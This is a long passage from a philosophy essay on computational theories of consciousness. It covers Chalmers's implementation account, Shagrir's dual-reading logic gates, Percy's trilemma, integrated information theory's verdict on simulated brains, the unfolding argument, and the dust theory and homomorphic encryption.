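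This is a good answer to the theory about odd-numbered years, but uniformity doesn't help much in choosing among computations. A law that an automaton needs at least a million parts to be conscious would also apply everywhere and at all times. It fits what each of us knows from our own case, and it is only a few words longer than a law with no minimum. Chalmers would reasonably ask why the number should be a million, but the simplest way to avoid choosing a number is to have no minimum, which would make thermostats conscious.

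A law's simplicity also depends on the terms we state it in. "Whatever implements M has experience E" is short only because "implements" stands for a long definition. If the law were basic, Chalmers's clauses about separate regions, reliable transitions and perhaps uniform mechanisms would be part of it, because nothing else in physics supplies them. Maxwell's equations don't need such clauses, since they relate quantities that have a value at every point in space.

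So a law about whole automata doesn't look basic, and Chalmers doesn't claim that it is. His candidate for the basic law is about information and sounds much simpler. But applying it requires a rule for which of a system's effects to trace, since a light switch has two states if we trace its effects to an ordinary lamp and a continuous range of them if we trace its effects to a lamp with a dimmer. Chalmers says that working out this rule is part of developing the theory. This is reasonable at an early stage, but until someone has done it, we can't tell whether the law is simple enough to answer Smart.

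Smart's own view has a similar problem. If a sensation is a brain process, someone still has to say whether it's the process described neuron by neuron or the one described molecule by molecule. A computer might share the neural process but not the molecular one.

### Which level of detail?

Chalmers's principle of organizational invariance applies to systems that match at a level fine enough to determine how they can behave. He has good reason to choose this level, since his thought experiments work only if a person whose neurons are replaced with silicon chips goes on talking and thinking as before.

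However, this reason to trust the principle at the level of neurons doesn't support the claim that experience depends on organization at that level. If experience depends on something coarser than neurons, a neuron-by-neuron copy will have that too, so the principle is still true. But if experience depends on something finer, the copy may lack it. Chalmers addresses this possibility by assuming that the arrangement of molecules inside a neuron is unlikely to affect experience unless it affects what the neuron does.

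We couldn't check this assumption by studying people. Every human brain is organized at the levels of regions, neurons and molecules, so a law about neurons and a law about molecules can make the same predictions about every human. Their predictions differ for an emulation that reproduces the neurons but leaves out the molecules. Chalmers accepts that testing becomes a serious problem if two equally simple theories both fit the data. He thinks this may well never happen, but it seems quite likely when the theories differ over which level of organization matters.

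"Fine enough to fix behaviour" also doesn't pick out a single level. If the neurons fix someone's behaviour, so do the molecules. Behaviour itself can be described in more or less detail. A description of someone typing might include only which key they press, or also how many milliseconds the finger takes to reach it. Chalmers says only that behaviour should have "some appropriate level of precision".

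One natural way to get a single level is to take the simplest description that still determines the behaviour and treat everything else as detail. Chalmers considered a principle based on this idea for finite-state automata (FSAs), under which a system gets its mental properties from the simpler of two nested automata. The principle is plausible in ordinary cases. If an emulated brain runs on a computer that is itself emulated by a second computer, we don't expect the operations the second computer uses to emulate the first to change what the brain feels.

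But the principle leads to behaviourism, as Chalmers pointed out. Some small automata show how. The push-button lamp is lit after an odd number of pushes. Another device counts pushes from 0 to 3, then starts again at 0, and is lit whenever its count is odd, so it behaves exactly like the lamp. We can simplify this device by merging any two states that would give the same outputs for every future series of inputs. This merges 0 with 2 and 1 with 3, leaving the lamp's automaton. A device that counts from 0 to 5 reduces to it in the same way.

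The theorem behind Chalmers's argument implies that merging states in this way always reduces two FSAs with the same behaviour to the same smallest automaton. That automaton would determine the mental properties of both systems, however different they were inside.

Even worse, the machine that tests for primes but always outputs zero shrinks to a single state, because its states can't be told apart from outside. The same would happen to a person with an intact brain and a permanently paralysed body, if we count only movements as outputs. The smallest automaton with this person's behaviour has one state, and every object runs that automaton, so the person would have the same mental life as a rock. Counting signals inside the brain as outputs would avoid this, but the answer would again depend on where we drew the boundary.

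Chalmers's move to combinatorial-state automata (CSAs), which have separate parts, doesn't seem enough by itself to avoid these results. His definition lets us treat a whole brain as a single part, and a CSA with one part is an FSA. A brain implements both this one-part automaton and the detailed one. If the principle applies to CSAs too, it leads from the detailed automaton to the one-part automaton, and from there to the smallest automaton with the same behaviour.

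Chalmers therefore has to drop the principle or limit how far we can merge parts. If he drops it, he needs another reason why an emulator's bookkeeping doesn't matter. If he sets a limit, he needs a reason for putting it there rather than elsewhere. Integrated information theory uses the level where a certain measure is highest, and some more recent proposals base the division into parts on the system's own dynamics. Chalmers's definition has no such rule.

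The opposite objection is that a pattern of cause and effect leaves out too much. Piper (2011) argues in *The "Human Mental State Multiple Realizability in Silicon Thesis" is False* that abstraction omits causal details that consciousness may need. He also disputes Chalmers's example of a grounded aeroplane, which supposedly keeps its causal topology but no longer flies. Piper replies that the causal organization of flight includes the flow of air past the wings, which the grounded plane has lost.

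He's right that Chalmers leaves out the air. But if we include it, a computer with a separate part for each small volume of air could have the same topology as the plane and its surroundings, and the computer still wouldn't fly. So Chalmers can keep his contrast between flying and having a mind. The example does show that whether two systems have the same organization depends on where we draw each system's boundary, as well as on the level of detail we choose.

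### Two minds in one circuit

Even if we settled on a level of detail, one system could still run two different computations at that level. In *Computation, implementation, cognition*, Shagrir shows this with an example he first published in 2001, without using Putnam's tricks.

The example is an electronic gate with two inputs and one output, each carrying between 0 and 10 volts. We can call voltages below 2.5 low, those from 2.5 to 5 middle and those above 5 high. If both inputs are high, the output is high. If both are low, it's low. In every other case it's middle. To treat the gate as a piece of digital logic, we have to decide which voltages count as 1. We could count only high voltages, or we could count middle voltages too:

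| Inputs | Output | Only high counts as 1 | Middle and high count as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| low, middle | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | middle | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| middle, middle | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| middle, high | middle | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |

If only high counts as 1, this is an AND gate, which outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. If middle also counts as 1, it's an OR gate, which outputs 1 when at least one input is 1. Both descriptions hold for every possible pair of inputs, including pairs the gate never receives, so both pass Chalmers's test.

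A row of AND gates on one reading doesn't have to be a row of OR gates on the other. Shagrir describes another gate, whose output is high if both inputs are high, low if either is low, and middle otherwise. It's an AND gate on both readings. If we alternate the two kinds of gate, four in a row will be AND, AND, AND, AND on one reading and AND, OR, AND, OR on the other. He concludes that with enough gates like these, we could build a machine that runs an automaton sufficient for a mind and, at the same time, another automaton just as complex.

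One of his examples doesn't work, however. He describes a third gate as an XOR gate when only high counts as 1 (its output is 1 if exactly one input is) and as a NAND gate when middle counts too (its output is 0 only if both inputs are 1). Suppose its inputs are 3 volts (middle) and 6 volts (high). XOR requires a high output and NAND requires a low one, so no gate can be both. A NOT gate, which swaps 0 and 1, has a similar problem. If it works when only high counts as 1, its output on the other reading must always be 1. This gap matters because we can't build a general-purpose computer out of AND and OR gates alone.

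We can repair the construction by dividing the voltages into four bands. The top two bands count as 1 on one reading, and the second and fourth count as 1 on the other. Each voltage then carries two independent bits, and we can build a gate for any pair of logical operations, so the two computations share wires much as two telephone calls can share a cable. The second grouping is less natural than the ones Shagrir wanted, because its bands aren't next to each other, but Chalmers's definition allows it.

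The same method can produce two copies of one automaton in different states. Shagrir imagines a system in which one mind experiences a wholly red ball while another, made of the same voltages, experiences a wholly blue one. Neither mind would have to know about the other. He claims only that the laws of nature allow such systems and that we could probably build one, not that human brains are like this.

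He then considers ways to exclude the extra mind. One is to decide which voltages count as 1 by looking at what the circuit controls. If anything above 2.5 volts moves an arm, perhaps middle voltages should count as 1. But in another system, a middle voltage might move the arm a little and a high one might move it a lot, and we could again count either only the large movements or the small ones too. Another way is to require a particular kind of physical output, but then a robot with metal arms could never have the same mind as a person with arms of flesh.

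Another possible rule, which builds on work by Matthias Scheutz, associates minds only with the automaton that captures all of a system's causal structure, given some accepted way of grouping its physical states. For Shagrir's first gate, that automaton would be a gate with three values, so the system would have at most one mind. Shagrir calls this rule ad hoc and points out that a person could lose their mind if some of their neurons turned out to have three stable states instead of two. The rule makes minds depend on details that don't seem to matter, whereas the principle about simpler automata ignores everything except behaviour.

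### Minds as pairs

Chalmers had already accepted that one object could have two minds. He observes that a powerful enough computer running two complex AI programs at once would naturally have a mind for each. He suggests that mental properties belong to a pair, made up of a system and a CSA it implements. Alternatively, we could call the pair a "system", so one piece of matter could contain several systems.

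If every qualifying automaton that an object implements has its own mind, nobody has to choose which description of the object is correct. This deals with one form of the charge. An object that can be read as computing either AND or OR implements both computations, whichever one a person attends to, and both minds exist if the computations qualify.

This view implies a large number of minds. Shagrir thinks the extra minds would be deluded and have no effects of their own, and that they make the computational theory less plausible. This objection isn't decisive, because a circuit with two independent bits on each wire would be very unusual, and it wouldn't be surprising if a machine designed to run two programs had two minds.

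Ordinary brains are a more serious problem. We can leave one neuron out of our description of a brain and treat its signals as external inputs. A person with an electrode in place of one neuron would surely be conscious, and an intact brain minus that neuron has the same organization as that person's brain. With 10¹¹ neurons, there are 10¹¹ ways to leave out one and about 5 × 10²¹ ways to leave out two. Each gives a different automaton, and so a different pair. Chalmers could say that all these pairs share one mind, but two programs on one computer don't share a mind, so he'd need a rule for when pairs do. The pairs remove the need to choose a description, but we still don't know how many minds there are.

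### Percy's trilemma

Percy uses several simple devices to show that a system's boundary, its inputs and outputs, and their meaning are all open to choice. He argues that such choices will force supporters of any computational theory to give up something they want.

For example, a grandfather clock divides half a day into 12 equal parts if we watch the hour hand pass the numbers. But the hour and minute hands also meet 11 times in half a day, at equal intervals, so someone who had to take 11 evenly spaced pills in that time could use the same clock unchanged. Similarly, an electronic half-adder, which adds two binary digits, has one output for the sum and one for the carry. It's an XOR gate if we look only at the sum, and an AND gate if we look only at the carry. If we hold one input at 1, the sum is always the opposite of the other input.

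According to Percy, supporters of computational theories hope to have three things:

- **Causal relevance:** the computation behind an experience does something, such as turning information from the senses into action.
- **Substrate neutrality:** any suitable material will do.
- **Assignment discrimination:** the theory counts a modest number of things as conscious, and doesn't surround each of them with a great many other conscious beings.

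His trilemma is that every theory he examines has to weaken at least one of these. The way it does this depends on the theory and on which choice causes the problem.

The question of what a computation means is mainly a problem for theories that say consciousness requires representation. A pattern of 1s and 0s could be a number in binary or in decimal, or not a number at all. If consciousness requires meaning and no pattern has a meaning of its own, then nothing is conscious. If it's enough for a later step to process the result of an earlier one, then a pocket calculator and a sand timer both qualify. Chalmers avoids this problem because his automata need causal structure, not meaning. Percy agrees that such theories avoid it.

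The choice of inputs and outputs is less damaging than it looks. A theorist can say, as Chalmers would, that the half-adder runs all of its computations at once. We'd then have to find out whether ponds and trees run a conscious computation. Percy shows that a system doesn't have to run one just because its parts have an enormous number of possible arrangements. People often assume that it does, because a pail of water has around 10²⁷ atoms. A billion grains of sand on a flat surface also have an enormous number of arrangements, but each grain can fall to the surface only once, so it's hard to see how they could form a long chain of logic gates. This supports Chalmers's view that complicated automata are rare. But we can't search ponds for a conscious computation until someone specifies one, and Percy says that the conditions in current theories are so loose that very simple systems can meet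 them.

He thinks the hardest problem is where to draw a system's boundary. A person sitting by a river and the river affect each other. If every way of drawing a boundary counts, the two together also form a system, which we already know contains enough structure for a mind. The same goes for the person and the riverbank, or the person and half of the river.

Percy considers ways to exclude these combinations. A physical boundary, perhaps an electromagnetic field, would pick out one system, but then a computer without the right kind of field couldn't be conscious, whatever it computed. Another option is to attribute the experience only to the parts that run the conscious computation, so that including the river adds nothing. Percy worries that this would be too strict, since children stay conscious as their brains grow.

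That worry confuses where to draw a system's boundary with which automata are conscious, at least for a view like Chalmers's. A child's brain with some new neurons runs a new automaton, which can be conscious as well. The person and the river together also run a new automaton. To treat these cases differently, we need a reason to count the larger brain's automaton as conscious but not the one that includes the river. Chalmers can allow every boundary, but he hasn't specified the class of conscious automata. Until he does, he can't say whether there is one mind by the river or a great many.

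Percy ends by recommending that computationalists give up assignment discrimination and accept consciousness almost everywhere. He suspects that people resist this because we evolved to look for minds in things that respond to us, mostly people and other animals, and he sees little reason to trust that instinct about the rest of the universe. He also thinks we have little obligation to change what we do if we can't interact with these other subjects and have no idea what's good or bad for them.

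This is consistent, but it makes the law much less useful. We wanted to use the law to determine whether a particular simulation is conscious. If almost everything is conscious, the answer is yes, but we'd still need to know how many minds there are, what they feel, and which of them is the person who asked to be uploaded. Percy's argument about ethics also doesn't extend to simulations that talk to us, since we can interact with those.

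### Choosing what to care about

The writer Brian Tomasik thinks the disputes about levels, mappings and boundaries go on because there is no fact that would settle them. In *Which Computations Do I Care About?*, written mostly in 2013, he argues that "suffering" doesn't have a well-defined extent in the way that mass does. Physics consists of particles moving around, and we decide which movements to call suffering and how much to care about them. He compares consciousness to a table. The thing in the kitchen that holds the plates certainly is a table, but "table" isn't one of the basic ingredients of the universe.

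This changes what Putnam's rock and Searle's wall are evidence for. Chalmers has to show that the wall doesn't run the program. Tomasik can allow that it does under some contorted interpretation, and care about that interpretation hardly at all. In theory, he would count every interpretation of a physical process and give less weight to the more complicated ones. He suggests one way to set the weights:

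P(interpretation | algorithm) ∝ P(algorithm | interpretation) × P(interpretation)

The first term on the right is how easily someone would come up with this algorithm if we told them only the interpretation. The second is how common the kind of thing the interpretation describes is in general. Suppose a video-game character runs away when someone shoots at it. We could say it dislikes bullets, or that it loves them and runs away to savour each one. Creatures that run from what they enjoy are rare, and the character's code contains nothing about savouring, so the interpretation that it loves bullets gets very little weight.

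Under this approach, Shagrir's two readings of a gate are about equally simple and would count about equally. Tomasik also doesn't need a strict rule about counterfactuals. If dust happened to blow around in the pattern of a brain's activity for a second, he would care about it somewhat, even though it would have moved quite differently if the wind had changed. But he cares about what goes on inside a system, so he doubts that a giant lookup table is conscious, however well it behaves.

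Tomasik and Chalmers both rely heavily on simplicity, but Chalmers treats it as evidence about which law is true, while Tomasik uses it to decide how much to care. So Tomasik doesn't need to claim that the laws of nature tend to be simple. He does need a measure of simplicity, though, and he admits that what seems simple to us may reflect our own circumstances. He mostly assumes that we can recognize a strained interpretation when we see one. This works for the video game and probably for the wall, but it's less clear that it would work for an emulation that scrambles its data or runs on thousands of computers at once.

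The obvious objection is that a person's pain doesn't seem to depend on anybody interpreting them. Tomasik replies that the brain interprets itself. It constantly builds a simplified picture of its own activity, which is why the feeling of being conscious seems so basic. Chalmers would say that this explains why people believe they have experiences and talk about them, but not the experiences themselves. The two still disagree about whether anything is left to explain once we have explained what the brain does. The problem of arbitrary choices can't settle this, because someone who is sure that experience is a further fact can conclude that the law is hard to find, while someone who already doubts that will conclude that there is no law.

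The difference matters to anyone who is thinking about being uploaded. Suppose two of your friends know everything about how the emulation would work but disagree about whether it would feel anything. If Chalmers is right, one of them is mistaken, and nobody may ever find out which. If Tomasik is right, they may both know all the facts and just care about different things, and the same would be true if they were arguing about whether you feel anything now.

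## Integrated information theory's rule against computer simulations, 2014–2024

Chalmers's law requires someone to specify how finely two systems must match. Integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004, replaces that choice with a calculation. Given a full account of how a system's physical units affect one another, we can in principle use the theory to calculate which units make up a conscious subject, how conscious it is and what its experience is like. Supporters of the theory have concluded that an ordinary digital computer wouldn't share a person's experience even if it simulated that person's brain neuron by neuron.

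IIT's proponents hold that an experience is identical to a certain structure of causes and effects. No law has to connect the two, so they don't describe IIT as a bridging law. But we can still use the identity as we would use a law, to infer an experience from a physical description.

### From axioms to a number

Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, start from experience rather than the brain. They look for properties that every conceivable experience must have, which they call axioms. Suppose you wake up and see your bed against a white wall. The experience exists for you, is this particular experience, and is a single whole. It has a definite content, which leaves out the wall behind your head, and it has parts that are related to one another, such as the bed and the room. The theory turns each axiom into a requirement on physical systems,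 stated in terms of cause-effect power, the ability to affect things and be affected by them.

In outline, the calculation goes like this:

1. List the system's units and their possible states. Put the units into every combination of states and record what each unit does next.
2. Take some set of these units and hold everything outside it fixed.
3. Find the previous state and the next state that the set's current state most strongly specifies.
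4. Cut the set into parts by replacing the influences across the cut with noise, and measure how much less strongly the current state specifies the other two. The cut that does the least damage gives the set's integrated information, φ (phi).
5. Repeat this for every other set, including sets whose units are groups of smaller units, and find the highest φ.

Hanson and Walker (2019), in *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies*, use an example with two units, an AND gate and an OR gate. Each gate reads the previous values of both. When both gates are at 1, the AND gate should stay at 1, but replacing the signal from the OR gate with noise makes it drop to 0 half the time. When both gates are at 0, replacing the signal from the AND gate with noise disrupts the OR gate. Under the 2014 version of the theory, which Hanson and Walker use, the pair has some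 integration, written as a capital Φ, in every state.

If the first unit influenced the second but the second didn't influence the first, a cut that blocked only influence from the second to the first would change nothing. The least damaging cut would then do no damage, and the measure would be zero. So a system needs feedback to be conscious, although feedback isn't always enough.

The last step of the calculation applies the exclusion rule. Among overlapping sets of units, only the one with the highest φ is conscious. If part of someone's cortex scores 10, the same part without one neuron scores 9.9, and the person together with a nearby river scores almost nothing, then only the part that scores 10 is conscious. The rule therefore excludes the 10¹¹ brains that each lack one neuron, and Percy's combination of a person and a river. It also determines the grain of the units, because if groups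 of neurons score higher than single neurons or molecules, the groups are the units that count.

Unused machinery matters in IIT, as it does for Chalmers, because the calculation covers what the units would do in states they never enter. Albantakis (2025), in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, mentions two predictions that follow. Silent neurons may contribute to an experience if their connections work, and a change in connections may alter an experience even if the activity stays the same. Researchers are testing the first prediction, but they can't test the second by asking people what they experience, because the reports would stay the same.

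### A computer made of 117 gates

Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch applied the theory to brain simulations in *Consciousness* (2014). They compared a simulated brain to a simulated star, which doesn't bend space-time around the computer running the simulation. But the computer itself is as real as a brain, so they said we should analyse its physical components, such as its transistors. They suspected the computer would break up into many tiny conscious systems, each with very little integration, because each component in a digital circuit exchanges signals with only a few others.

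Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, worked this out for a computer small enough to analyse. They considered pairs of systems made of on-off units. In each pair, one system is a basic stored-program computer that simulates the other with full functional equivalence. Because the computer keeps its program in memory, it can simulate different systems without being rewired.

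*Only what exists can cause* (2022), an essay that uses IIT to defend free will, compares PQRS, a system of four logic gates, with a 117-gate computer that simulates it. The four gates of PQRS form a single system with φ above zero and a rich structure of causes and effects. The computer as a whole has a φ of zero. Some of its parts, such as the clock and the memory registers, have φ above zero, but their structures are trivial and would be the same if the computer were simulating something else.

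A set of 117 connected gates can score zero because the least damaging cut determines φ, so one harmless cut is enough. For example, if a clock drives the other gates and none of them affects the clock, cutting the path back to the clock changes nothing. Scoring the parts takes more work, because 117 two-state gates have about 1.7 × 10³⁵ joint states and just as many subsets. Albantakis says that the full calculation is feasible only for very small networks.

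Findlay and colleagues conclude that two systems can do the same things without having the same experiences, whatever the simulated system does. They infer that a digital computer could reproduce human behaviour, "possibly even by simulating the neurons in our brain", without reproducing human experience. *Only what exists can cause* adds that the size of the computer and the complexity of its target make no difference. If so, a computer would have the same trivial experiences whether it was simulating a brain in agony or calculating a payroll.

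Extending the result from four gates to a brain is an extrapolation, but a reasonable one, because loading a different program doesn't rewire the computer. Usher, Negro and colleagues (2023) point out in *When philosophical nuance matters* that IIT allows non-biological systems to be conscious if they have the right network structure, so the result doesn't depend on the computer being made of silicon. A machine with a separate physical component for each neuron, connected as the neurons are, might qualify, and *Only what exists can cause* leaves such "neuromorphic" computers aside.

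All of this assumes that IIT is true. Chalmers would reach the opposite conclusion about the same computer, because the memory locations that stand for P, Q, R and S depend on one another as the original gates did. He would treat the processor that carries the influence between them as a mere facilitator, whereas IIT treats the processor's gates, which make up most of the machine, as units like any others. The calculation therefore shows how much the two laws differ, but it gives someone who already accepts Chalmers's law no reason to switch to IIT.

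### Taking out the loops

The best-known objection to IIT concerns feedback. In *The unfolding argument*, Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019) direct it at every theory that identifies consciousness with a causal structure, including recurrent processing theory, which also requires feedback loops.

Unfolding a system means replacing its loops with extra components. The push-button lamp has a loop, because its next state depends on its present one. If we only need it to work for ten steps, we can use a row of ten XOR gates instead. The first gate combines the lamp's starting state with the first input, the second combines the result with the second input, and so on. The lamp then lights at the right times for every series of ten inputs, although no gate sends a signal back to an earlier one. A feedforward network that matched a person would be enormous, but the theory of computation doesn't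 rule it out.

Usher and colleagues quote the argument in full. In short, it says:

1. Science relies on physical measurements, including people's reports of their experiences.
2. For any system with feedback, there is a feedforward system with the same inputs and outputs.
3. No experiment can distinguish the two unless it looks inside them.
4. We can't assume in advance that anything we find inside is a sign of consciousness, because the brain's role in consciousness is what we're trying to discover.

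Suppose that a person's feedforward twin gives all the same answers as the person in an experiment. If the twin is conscious, IIT is false. If it isn't, IIT makes a claim that no experiment could support, and Doerig and colleagues consider such theories unscientific. They later described a version of this argument in which a computer simulating the person's brain controls a robot, so the objection also applies to what Findlay and colleagues infer about brains.

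An unfolded network is usually much bigger than the original, and one might think the difference in size matters. Hanson and Walker avoid this with feedforward twins that have exactly as many states as the originals. In the twin of their AND and OR pair, the first gate just keeps its own value, and the second is an OR gate that reads both. Each state of the pair has a counterpart in the twin:

| AND/OR pair | Next state | Counterpart in the twin | Next state |
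|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

The two systems go through the same sequence of states forever, except that the states are labelled differently. But the first has Φ above zero in all four states, while the second has no feedback and a Φ of zero.

Their other example has three gates and eight states. Two are XNOR gates, which output 1 when their inputs match, and the third is an XOR gate. The system's Φ is above zero in every state where it is defined. In its twin, one gate flips its own value at every step, another keeps its own value, and the third copies the second. The twin's states again correspond one to one with the original's, but its Φ is zero.

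According to Hanson and Walker, only some systems have a feedback-free counterpart of the same size. The system's states have to divide evenly into groups that move together, then into halves of those groups, and so on, which requires a lot of symmetry. Some computations with eight states, for example, can't run on three gates without feedback. Hanson and Walker still conclude that a measure of consciousness should give the same value to any two systems whose states follow one another in the same pattern.

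Hanson and Walker's second example shows a problem with that requirement. A gate that flips at every step is a clock, and a gate that keeps its value is a dial. Chalmers gave up automata whose states have no parts because of clocks and dials. Hanson and Walker's requirement is stricter than the one he gave up, since the systems' states must correspond one to one, but it still ignores how the parts interact. Chalmers's combinatorial-state automata would distinguish both systems from their twins, just as IIT does, so he could reject the requirement too.

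### What a person's report is worth

The unfolding argument also threatens Chalmers's law, because an unfolded brain would have a different causal topology from the original. Usher and colleagues make a similar point about functionalism in general. Many algorithms can produce the same behaviour, so if only behaviour counts as evidence, a theory that links consciousness to a particular algorithm is as untestable as IIT. They think the argument depends on assumptions closer to behaviourism than to the functionalism it is meant to defend. Cognitive scientists routinely use brain data to choose between algorithms, so Usher and colleagues conclude that the argument is flawed.

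Albantakis has a more direct reply. Healthy adults have the experiences they report, so they can confirm from their own case that the reports are right, which an unconscious twin could not do. She concludes that researchers should test IIT on people and, if it does well, extend it to machines. She argues that IIT already explains why the cerebellum, which has more neurons than the cortex, apparently contributes nothing to experience. According to the theory, the reason is the cerebellum's modular and mostly one-way wiring.

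Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) answer in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument* that IIT undermines this evidence. If the same reports can come from a system with no experience, then experience isn't what produces them, and we can't trust them. But IIT's axioms rest on such reports, so anyone who accepts the theory has to give up the axioms.

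This goes a little too far. Reports could be reliable in human brains even if they're unreliable in unfolded ones, just as a thermometer can be reliable although someone could build a fake that always shows the same numbers. Still, the twin would say that its own experience is immediate and irrefutable, list the same axioms and publish the same formula, even though it has no experience according to that formula. Chalmers's zombies would also be wrong about having experience, but he thinks the laws of nature rule them out, whereas if IIT is true, we could in principle build one.

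The replacement arguments raise the same difficulty for IIT. Suppose surgeons replace a patch of someone's visual cortex with a digital computer that sends the same signals to the rest of the brain. According to IIT, the patch would probably drop out of the conscious system, and the person would lose part of their visual experience. Yet they would notice nothing and go on describing the whole scene. Shanahan (2015), in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, uses variations on neuron replacement to criticize IIT's verdict on computers, and also finds tensions in how the theory treats self-knowledge. He doesn't reject the theory outright or defend functionalism in its place. Supporters of IIT can reply, as Schwitzgebel did to Chalmers, that introspection might miss such a change. But this reply is harder for them to defend than for him, because they got their axioms by introspection.

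### Where the choices went

IIT removes some arbitrary choices. It needs no minimum size for a mind, and its supporters accept the consequences. In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected that, under IIT, a simple circuit for decoding an error-correcting code would be far more conscious than a person if it were large enough. Aaronson recounts in *Giulio Tononi and Me* that Tononi sent him a fourteen-page rebuttal whose title mentions "the conscious grid". Albantakis argues that it would be unscientific to add a size limit, or to require that the system be biological, merely to avoid an uncomfortable result.

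The exclusion rule is harder to justify. It is supposed to follow from the axiom that every experience is definite, containing what it contains and nothing more. That may be true of your experience, but it doesn't rule out another experience that overlaps with yours. If a smaller group of your neurons had an experience of its own, that experience could be just as definite, and you wouldn't know about it. *Only what exists can cause* adds the principle that, of all the candidates in one piece of matter, only the one that exists the most really exists. This principle gives the rule a rationale, but you can't discover it by examining your own experience.

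Exclusion also produces sudden jumps. Suppose we gradually connect two people's brains, each of which scores 10. While the joined system scores 9.99, there are two subjects. When it reaches 10.01, a single subject replaces them, although hardly anything has changed physically. Chalmers's argument about fading qualia assumes that the laws of nature contain no jumps like this. Someone who shares that assumption has a reason to reject the exclusion rule, even if the rule leaves nothing for an observer to choose.

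The result also depends on the formula. Hanson and Walker note that one could accept all the axioms and still doubt that Φ measures what they require. Tononi and his colleagues have revised the mathematics several times. Albantakis and colleagues claim that the 2022 version's measure of information is the only one consistent with the theory's requirements. If they're right, the formula isn't arbitrary given those requirements. Otherwise, another formula might put the maximum somewhere else, and a different set of neurons would be conscious.

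Anyone applying the formula has to specify the units first. Albantakis and colleagues would ideally start from the smallest units that we can observe and manipulate. Tononi and Koch suggested transistors for a computer. The 117 units in the worked example are logic gates, each of which consists of several transistors in a real computer. Exclusion is meant to settle which units to use by comparing grains, but it can compare only the candidates we give it.

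Kanai and Ma object that treating hardware elements as the units is itself a choice made from outside. A unit could instead be a mixture of several elements, which might capture the system's own organization better. For example, we can describe the AND and OR pair by the value of the OR gate and by whether the two gates differ. Whether they differ stays the same from one step to the next. The OR gate will be at 1 after the next step if it is at 1 now or if the gates differ now. Described this way, the pair is identical to its feedforward twin, so whether the device has feedback depends on how we describe it.

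Both descriptions use features that we can observe and manipulate. Flipping only the AND gate changes whether the gates differ without changing the OR gate. If we flip both gates, the OR gate's value changes but whether they differ does not. IIT's supporters could insist that each unit be a separate object in its own place, but they would have to explain why experience depends on this. Their requirement resembles the one about regions in Chalmers's own definition, which he called somewhat arbitrary.

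They could also allow both descriptions and use the exclusion rule to pick the one with the higher Φ. The pair's Φ would then stay above zero, but the twin's would be above zero too, because we can redescribe the twin as an AND and OR pair by the same method. A network without feedback between its physical parts could therefore count as conscious. The verdict on the 117-gate computer would also be open again, since zero Φ for its gates doesn't guarantee zero Φ for every mixture of them.

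Kanai and Ma don't assume exclusion either, though they don't call it false. Without exclusion, a simulated brain could have experiences at the level of its simulated neurons, regardless of what the transistors running the simulation were doing.

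## Encrypted and scattered computations, 1994–2025

Chalmers's definition of implementation requires only that a suitable mapping from physical states to formal ones exists, not that anyone knows it or could find it. This makes little difference for a pendulum or a lamp, but it matters a great deal if a mind's states are scattered across the universe or encrypted so well that nobody could ever identify them.

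### Minds in the dust

Greg Egan's science-fiction novel *Permutation City* (1994) imagines uploads called Copies. A character named Paul Durham has a computer calculate his Copy's states out of order, jumping ten seconds ahead and then filling in the missing moments backwards. The Copy notices nothing unusual. This leads to the dust theory, which holds that if the arrangement of the states in time and space makes no difference to the experience, perhaps nothing has to bring them together. One moment of a person's life could be a pattern in some dust here, and the next a pattern in a gas cloud a million years ago.

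Chalmers's causal condition excludes this case. Suppose the dust matches a state in which you hear a question, and the gas cloud matches the state in which you start to answer. If the dust had matched a different question, the gas cloud would have been the same, so it wouldn't have matched the start of the right answer. As with Putnam's rock, the match covers only one sequence of states, which someone picked out afterwards. A simulation could still meet the condition if it spent a year in storage between two steps, or ran each step on a different planet, provided that each state determines the next.

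Egan replies in *The Dust Theory*, a page of answers to readers' questions, that the whole point of the theory is that causality is nothing more than correlation between states. But even on that view, a causal correlation has to hold in more than one case, as it does when people drop cups and they fall, and the dust and the gas cloud match only once. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Chalmers on Computation* calls Chalmers's account the most satisfactory response to the dust theory they have come across, as long as we grant a notion of reliable causation that isn't too liberal.

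Egan himself doesn't take the theory very seriously, because the world is too orderly. He argues that if every arrangement of dust that contained an observer counted, observers surrounded by chaos would outnumber those who see uniform laws by billions to one. An online essay, *Dust*, objects instead that the mapping that picks out the right states would contain all the information those states were supposed to supply, and that finding it would take as much computing as running the mind in the ordinary way.

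Egan also admits that Durham's experiment proves nothing, since the starting state determines what the Copy will say at the end. He admits too that nobody could skip ten seconds without calculating the states in between. In a feasible version, the computer would first calculate those states in some obscure code. The code might look like nonsense to anyone watching, but each state would still cause the next, so the causal condition wouldn't exclude the computation.

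### Computing on data without reading it

Craig Gentry showed in 2009 that a computer can run any program on encrypted data without decrypting the data first. This technique, called fully homomorphic encryption, produces an encrypted answer that only someone with the secret key can read.

Wegloop and Vach (2020), in *Ambiguous encryption implies that consciousness cannot be simulated*, give a toy version. To encrypt a bit, we add it to a multiple of a secret prime number. To decode it, we divide by the prime and take the remainder. If the key is 101, then:

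- 1 could become 4 × 101 + 1 = 405
- another 1 could become 7 × 101 + 1 = 708
- 0 could become 3 × 101 = 303

Multiplying two bits gives the result of an AND gate. 405 × 708 is 286,740, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by the key, and 405 × 303 is 122,715, which leaves 0. Subtracting a bit from 1 gives the result of a NOT gate, and 1 − 405 is −404, which leaves 0. Someone can do this arithmetic and get the right encrypted results without knowing the key or the bits. We can build any circuit from AND and NOT gates, so the method works for whole programs.

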